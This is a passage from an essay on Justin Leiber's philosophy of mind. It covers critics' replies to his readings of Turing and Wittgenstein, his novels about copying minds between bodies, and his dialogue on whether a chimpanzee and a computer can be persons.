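A finite table of inputs and responses, however large, might not describe a brain completely. A brain meets only finitely many inputs in its lifetime but might still be able to respond to infinitely many, just as there is no longest English sentence. Proudfoot and Copeland also described an imaginary network in which a cell fires only if all the relationships of a certain kind among its neighbours meet some condition. Some networks of this type would behave in ways that no Turing machine could reproduce, though Proudfoot and Copeland admitted that nobody knew whether living tissue could work that way.

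Even if a Turing machine could simulate the brain, that would not show that the brain computes. A computer can predict a planet's path, but people don't think the planet computes it. The computational theory of mind requires both that an algorithm can calculate what the brain does and that the brain follows such an algorithm.

The objection succeeds against Leiber's argument but barely weakens the theory. Nobody has found anything in a brain that a Turing machine could not simulate, and many scientists hold the theory because it explains things. They can still hold it as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, whereas Leiber presented it as something we already know.

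### Turing's networks and Leiber's slips

The critics were much happier with Leiber's attention to a little-known report Turing wrote in 1948. In it Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of simple on-off units connected largely at random and synchronised by a clock. In the basic design, each unit takes signals from two others and switches off only if both were on. Turing thought a teacher could organise such a network by suitable interference, much as education organises a child, and that an infant's cortex might be a machine of this kind.

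This was an early form of connectionism, which models the mind with networks of neuron-like units. Historians usually credit the idea of training a random network to the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose book came out in 1949. Turing had no computer that could run his networks, so he worked through them with pencil and paper. Later pioneers did not know about his report. Leiber got one detail wrong when he suggested that Turing's networks had weighted connections, which pass on a signal more or less strongly and are used in nearly all modern networks. Turing does not seem to have considered them.

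Proudfoot and Copeland listed several other slips:

- Leiber gave Turing a major part in developing Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer. Turing declined to join the project and was in the United States during the crucial advances.
- He credited Turing with naming the ACE, a computer planned at the National Physical Laboratory. John Womersley, who worked there, chose the name.
- He dated Turing's 1936 paper to 1937, as Hodges had also done, and called the 1950 paper "Computer Machinery and Intelligence" instead of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".
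- He wrote that Turing had described the smallest possible universal machine, which Turing had not done.

None of these mistakes affects an argument, though the one about Colossus is serious in a book that covers the history of the field.

Leiber kept his high opinion of Turing. *Turing's golden* (2006), a 34-page article in *Philosophical Psychology*, argues that Turing's achievements in logic, computing, psychology and biology form a coherent whole and had prospered in the fifty years since his death. It includes a proof that any formal language able to express arithmetic contains undecidable formulas, so Leiber knew that Turing had found the limits of computation as well as its powers. In 2006, the claim that Turing's work had prospered was more accurate for his mathematics than for his test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by the end of the century, programs in the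 annual Loebner Prize competition, a version of the Turing test, had come nowhere near Turing's standard. Language models have since made Leiber's verdict more plausible.

### Five red apples

Wittgenstein is an unexpected ally for a cognitive scientist, since most readers think he opposed the whole idea of explaining thought by processes inside the head. Leiber based his case largely on the opening of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where a customer's slip of paper asks a grocer for five red apples. The grocer does the following:

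1. He opens the drawer marked "apples".
2. He looks up "red" in a chart and finds a colour sample beside it.
3. He counts from one to five, and for each number takes an apple that matches the sample.

Wittgenstein did not mention any picture of redness in the grocer's mind or any object that the word "five" stands for. The grocer knows how to use the words, and Wittgenstein thought that for most purposes the meaning of a word is its use. Leiber noticed that each of the grocer's steps looks like something a computer could do. He concluded that for Wittgenstein the meaning of a word is its role in a step-by-step physical procedure, and that Wittgenstein had therefore anticipated the computational theory of mind.

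Proudfoot and Copeland replied that a step simple for a grocer may not break down into steps simple enough for a computer. This doubt was reasonable in the early 1990s, but a machine with a camera can now pick out red apples. They also saw no reason to suppose that all other uses of language, such as joking or consoling someone, follow a fixed procedure, as fetching apples might.

Their main objection uses Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it. Suppose one child copies 2, 4, 6, 8 from the blackboard without knowing what the numbers are for, while another continues the series and crosses out a classmate's 9. Both have written the right numbers, but only the second is following the rule. For Wittgenstein, following a rule requires a community that customarily uses it, training in right and wrong ways to go on, and a readiness to judge one's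 own performance and other people's. On this view, matching the grocer's behaviour by fetching five red apples isn't enough to show that a computer understands the order.

Leiber might have appealed to Turing's "child machine", which a teacher would train with rewards and punishments. Proudfoot and Copeland suggested that a follower of Wittgenstein would call this make-believe, like saying that a doll is thinking. That seems too dismissive of a machine that takes correction and corrects others. Wittgenstein's remarks don't settle the harder question of whether such a machine could also belong to a human custom.

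They had another argument against enlisting Wittgenstein. On the usual computational account, people understand a sentence by translating it into symbols in the brain. Wittgenstein had objected to older theories by asking how anyone understands the inner symbols. If that takes another translation, the explanation never ends. If the inner symbols have meaning because of what they do, spoken words could too, and the translation explains nothing about meaning.

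A cognitive scientist can answer that the inner symbols serve a different purpose, which is to explain how a brain manages to use words at all. A description of the grocer's behaviour leaves that open. Proudfoot and Copeland accepted that science might discover such causes, but they denied that this would answer Wittgenstein's question about what understanding is. Leiber thought Wittgenstein had stopped where the scientist takes over. That is a reasonable view of what remains to be explained, but it is hard to defend as a reading of Wittgenstein, because he repeatedly rejected the kind of explanation Leiber wanted to add.

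Leiber does not seem to have published a direct reply. He returned to the grocer in *On what sort of speech act Wittgenstein's investigations is* (1997), where his question, as the title indicates, was what kind of speech act the whole *Investigations* is. A speech act is something a person does by speaking or writing, such as promising or ordering. Leiber began by complaining that philosophers who study speech acts look mostly at single phrases and short sentences, with "five red apples" as Wittgenstein's standard example. The opening does not mention computers or his critics. In the same year, Proudfoot (1997) argued again, in *On Wittgenstein on Cognitive Science*, that Wittgenstein's criticisms of the old picture of the mind also apply to much of the computational one, and she again cited Leiber's book for the view she opposed.

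## Science fiction and the dialogue on persons

### *Beyond Rejection*

Leiber based his first novel, *Beyond Rejection* (1980), on the idea that if the mind is a program, it might be copied from one brain and run in another. Ismael Forth dies in an accident, and specialists load a recording of his mind into the living but mindless body of a woman, Sally Cadmus. The body has a prehensile tail, which SF Encyclopedia explains as a modification for moving in free fall. The title plays on the way a patient's body may reject a transplanted organ, since in the novel Forth's mind may reject its new body.

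The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted the novel's ten-page account of the operation in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), and more philosophers have probably read that excerpt than the whole novel. The anthology also includes Turing's 1950 paper, Searle's Chinese room, and stories by Jorge Luis Borges and Stanislaw Lem. The New York Review of Books called it "almost a hodgepodge". Leiber's excerpt is in the part titled "Mind as Program". In his characters' slang, "ghouls" are the specialists who deal with the body after an accident, and "vampires" are those who deal with the recorded mind.

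Leiber assumes in the story that the person who wakes up is Forth. Philosophers had been arguing about such cases for almost three hundred years. *Further Reading*, the annotated book list at the back of the anthology, starts with John Locke, who imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body with the prince's memories. Locke thought this man would be the same person as the prince and would answer only for what the prince had done, and on that view Forth has survived.

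Leiber's case is harder than Locke's because doctors can play a recording more than once. His character Austin Worms has his mind taped every six months, "just to be safe". Suppose Worms makes a tape in January and dies in May, and doctors play the tape in a spare body. The person who wakes up remembers nothing after January, but people survive amnesia, so perhaps Worms has survived too. Suppose instead that the doctors play the tape while Worms is still alive. A second man wakes up with his memories, and Worms, in the next room, feels no different. If Worms then dies, it is hard to see how he could survive as the second man.

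The English philosopher Bernard Williams had made a similar objection in the 1950s. If two people both wake up with Forth's memories, each has an equal claim to be Forth. They can't both be him, because they would then be the same person, yet one may be asleep while the other is having lunch. Derek Parfit, another English philosopher, concluded that identity matters less than people think, and that having someone carry on your memories and character is about as good as surviving. Parfit's view would give Worms a reason to keep making tapes, though not quite the same reason as his own.

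Williams also doubted that a personality could move freely between bodies. He asked whether a peasant's voice and face could express an emperor's way of speaking and smiling. Leiber seems to have taken this difficulty seriously, since much of the novel is about how Forth gets used to his new body. In "Where Am I?", a story by Dennett in the same anthology, the narrator also acquires a new body and soon adjusts to it. If a mind were as separate from its body as a program is from a particular computer, Forth should adjust just as easily. His trouble suggests that physical habits were a large part of who he was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tape contains all of him.

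Hofstadter and Dennett added a comment doubting that anyone could ever make such tapes, because much of a brain's programming is in its hardware. A program moves easily between laptops because manufacturers build laptops to run the same instructions. Brains have no common standard, and each stores what it has learned largely in the connections between its own cells. To give Cadmus's brain a memory of Forth's childhood, the doctors would have to rewire it, which would be closer to building Forth a new brain than to playing a tape. This doubt concerns the method of transfer, so thinking could still be a kind of computation even if nobody could ever move it between brains.

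Reviewing the book in the science fiction games magazine *Ares* in January 1981, Greg Costikyan described it as both a fast-paced thriller and a psychological novel about how Forth gradually accepts the body. He also called it "a superbly written and thoroughly civilized book".

### The later novels

In *Beyond Humanity* (1987), humans, a computer and chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence work together to contact extraterrestrials, and the main character has to deal with the claims of apes and computers to be persons. If such different minds can share a task that difficult, it is harder to explain why only the humans should count as persons. But the enhancement makes the question easier than it is in real life. The case of a chimpanzee that scientists have altered to reason like a human reveals little about what people owe to the ordinary chimpanzees in their laboratories.

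*Beyond Gravity* (1988) puts humans in the chimpanzees' place. Alien anthropologists have long studied Earth and publish their findings in a journal whose title translates roughly as "Primitivity Review". Few readers would agree that humans matter less because cleverer beings find them primitive, and those who reject that inference can't dismiss chimpanzees for being less clever than humans. In a short profile of Leiber, Tim Adye thought Leiber had managed a tense plot and some local colour from twenty-second-century Houston and Oxford, despite the academic subject matter.

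The two fantasy novels, *The Sword and the Eye* and *The Sword and the Tower*, make up the *Saga of the House of Eigin*. They are sword and sorcery, a genre that Leiber's father named, and have little to do with the philosophy of mind.

### The hearing

Hackett, a publisher of philosophy books, suggested that Leiber also use the themes of *Beyond Humanity* in a dialogue. The dialogue, *Can Animals and Machines Be Persons?*, came out in 1985, two years before the novel, so he must have been well into writing the novel by then.

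A chimpanzee named Washoe-Delta and a computer named AL are the only occupants left on a space station that the authorities intend to destroy. Two lawyers, Goodman and Godwin, argue about whether either of them is a person with a right to go on living.

The dialogue takes the form of a United Nations hearing, and it concerns survival more than employment. A review on the site Pagan Book Reviews, which quotes the book by page number, describes a United Nations debate about a station due for destruction. SF Encyclopedia less accurately describes a court case between a space company and a civil liberties group over whether the chimpanzee and the computer are tools or employees. Adye's profile gives the same account in the same words, but the encyclopedia entry carries the initials TA, so Adye probably wrote both.

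The same reviewer finished Leiber's dialogue in under an hour, found that he favoured neither side and thought everyone should read it. The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book quotes two academics, one of whom, Peter Manicas, called it "beautifully written and psychologically acute". Shops quote praise to sell books, so the reviewer's opinion is better evidence of how the book struck an ordinary reader.

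Neither lawyer can be assumed to speak for Leiber. Three years later he defended Descartes on animals and seems to have doubted that animals are conscious, which does not fit easily with a campaign for chimpanzees.

### What a person must be able to do

In his introduction, Leiber defined a person as an entity "that thinks and feels and acts, that counts and is accountable", whereas "human" is a biological term. He suggested that someone who is brain-dead might still be a human but not a person, and that some persons may not be human.

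He also called the discussion "naturalistic", meaning that he would presume, at least to begin with, that counting and being accountable go together with having thoughts and feelings. If that presumption holds, a lawyer at the hearing who shows that the chimpanzee thinks and feels has nearly proved the case, and the other side has to explain why the chimpanzee still doesn't count.

When Leiber wrote, the case for chimpanzees rested largely on two kinds of research. From 1966 Allen and Beatrice Gardner taught sign language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, and Leiber evidently named his chimpanzee character after her. But in 1979 Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky hoping for similar results, concluded that Nim mostly imitated his teachers and never learned grammar. *Further Reading* calls Terrace's book a "wet blanket" on the enthusiasm but predicts that the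 other side will fight back.

Gordon Gallup's experiments have held up better. He put dabs of paint on the foreheads of sleeping chimpanzees that were used to mirrors. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the paint and then examined their fingers. They evidently recognised themselves. This is good evidence of some self-awareness, though an animal can recognise its own face without being able to think about its future or its obligations to others.

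The computer's lawyer would have nearly the opposite problem. An artificial intelligence may plan and give reasons for its decisions, but it lacks the nervous system and shared ancestry with us that are our usual grounds for thinking a chimpanzee with a broken arm is in pain. An argument that frees the chimpanzee may therefore not help the computer.

One passage in the dialogue helps answer a common objection to counting the computer as a person, that it is only a collection of parts, none of which can think. A speaker describes an animal's body as an extreme case of a "collective individual", in which each cell carries on "a miniature life". People still regard the animal as one organism. By the same reasoning as the systems reply to Searle, the computer could be a person even though its parts cannot think. The comparison doesn't show that it is one, since a city also consists of many small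 lives and hardly anyone considers a city a person in Leiber's sense.

### Extending the word "person"

Leiber's lawyers also note that in many cultures women did not count as "people" until recently. In 1894 the United States Supreme Court left it to the courts of Virginia to decide whether the word "person", in a statute on who could practise law, included women. Canadian women became "persons" who could sit in the Senate only in 1929, after an appeal to the Privy Council in London.

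A real court had already considered the same question about animals. Midgley's *Persons and Non-Persons* begins with two men who released a pair of bottlenose dolphins from a marine laboratory at the University of Hawaii in May 1977. At their trial, the defence wanted to argue that the men had acted to prevent a greater harm to "another", which raised the question of whether a dolphin is a person. The courts held that a dolphin was not "another" in the legal sense.

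The historical argument is probably the most moving one on the side of the chimpanzee and the computer. It holds that confident people have been wrong before about who counts as a person, so confidence now is worth little. But the old exclusions were wrong even by their own standards, because women could plainly reason, argue and keep promises as well as the men who excluded them. A lawyer who points out that a chimpanzee cannot do these things is not repeating that mistake. Past errors are a reason to check the evidence again, but they don't determine the result.

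The best argument against counting a chimpanzee as a person is that Leiber's definition requires a person to be accountable, and nobody would put a chimpanzee on trial for biting a keeper. A New York appeals court used this reasoning in 2014 when it refused to treat a real chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person, because chimpanzees cannot take on legal duties or answer for what they do.

Babies and some adults with severe brain damage cannot be held accountable either, yet they all count. If babies count because they belong to a kind of creature that normally becomes accountable, their standing depends on what other people can do. It seems better to admit that counting and being accountable are separate. A chimpanzee can then count without being accountable, and a machine might be accountable in some sense, by explaining and correcting its own decisions, without having any feelings to consider.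 This helps the case for the chimpanzee but undermines Leiber's presumption that the two go together.

It also suggests that the hearing relies too heavily on the word "person". Someone can think it wrong to blow up a station with a chimpanzee on board simply because the chimpanzee would suffer or die. When the New York case reached the state's highest court in 2018, Judge Eugene Fahey wrote that a chimpanzee may arguably not be a person but is certainly not merely a thing. The computer's lawyer can take this middle position only if the machine can feel. But the technicians could perhaps save AL as Leiber's doctors saved Forth. If the program is what matters, they could copy AL before destroying the station, whereas Washoe-Delta would have to leave by shuttle.

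### Solipsism and species

The philosopher Larry Hauser later discussed a short passage on the problem of other minds from the dialogue. In it, a speaker says, "We can't write solipsism species-wide." Solipsism here is the idea that each of us can be certain only of our own mind. The speaker complains that people claim to know intimately that all other humans think and feel, but demand further, perhaps impossible, proof from chimpanzees, computers or visitors from space.

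Hauser (1993) used the point in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) had proposed a stricter version of the Turing test, in which a machine would have to do everything a person can do in the physical world as well as in conversation. But he also held that no behaviour, however complete, is evidence that anyone else has a mind. Searle's defenders took the less drastic view that other people presumably have minds because their brains are like our own, and each of us knows that we have a mind and a brain.

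Hauser objected that this generalises from a single case. Each of us has observed only one mind from the inside. That mind belongs to a human, but also to someone of a particular height, born in a particular year, and a single case can't show which of these facts matter. Crediting the dialogue, Hauser wrote that "the solipsistic predicament pertains to individuals, not species". We can't observe other humans' minds from the inside either. As Leiber also argued in defending the Turing test, we already judge other people by their words and behaviour, so we can't refuse to consider the same kind of evidence from a chimpanzee.

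Hauser also warned against setting the standard too high. People say that a dog wants to go out without checking whether it could pass a Turing test. If failing the test showed that a computer's apparent abilities were not real, it would also show that a cat's were not.

The philosopher William Lycan made a similar argument for an imaginary humanoid robot named Harry. In the version on the National Humanities Center's page *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), he called someone who grants Harry beliefs but not feelings a chauvinist, and argued for a strong presumption that the same standards apply to robots and people. Harry is easier to sympathise with than AL because he looks human. The argument for a computer without a face has to rest entirely on what the computer does.

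The point works only against people who claim to know that other humans have minds. Harnad did not claim this in 1991, and Hauser could only reply that no theory is worth accepting if it requires such scepticism. His reply seems fair, since almost nobody can live as a solipsist.

A more troublesome objection is that humans may really have better access to one another's minds. Harnad (2016), in *Animal sentience*, pointed out that people can tell each other what they feel, so within our species the problem arises only when someone cannot speak, as in infancy or a coma. He added that humans are unusually good at recognising from behaviour when others are in states like their own. This ability works best on creatures built like us. A grimace that means pain on a human face may mean something else on a chimpanzee's, and a computer may have nothing like a grimace.

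Leiber's speaker can accept all of this. Judgements about a chimpanzee's mind are less certain because we have better access to human minds, but they are still possible, and researchers can improve them by studying chimpanzees. For machines, the difficulty is greater than the dialogue acknowledges. A language model can now produce the sentence "I am in pain", but it learned language from human writing and might produce that sentence whether or not it felt anything. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of pain than a neighbour's would be, because of its training rather than its species.
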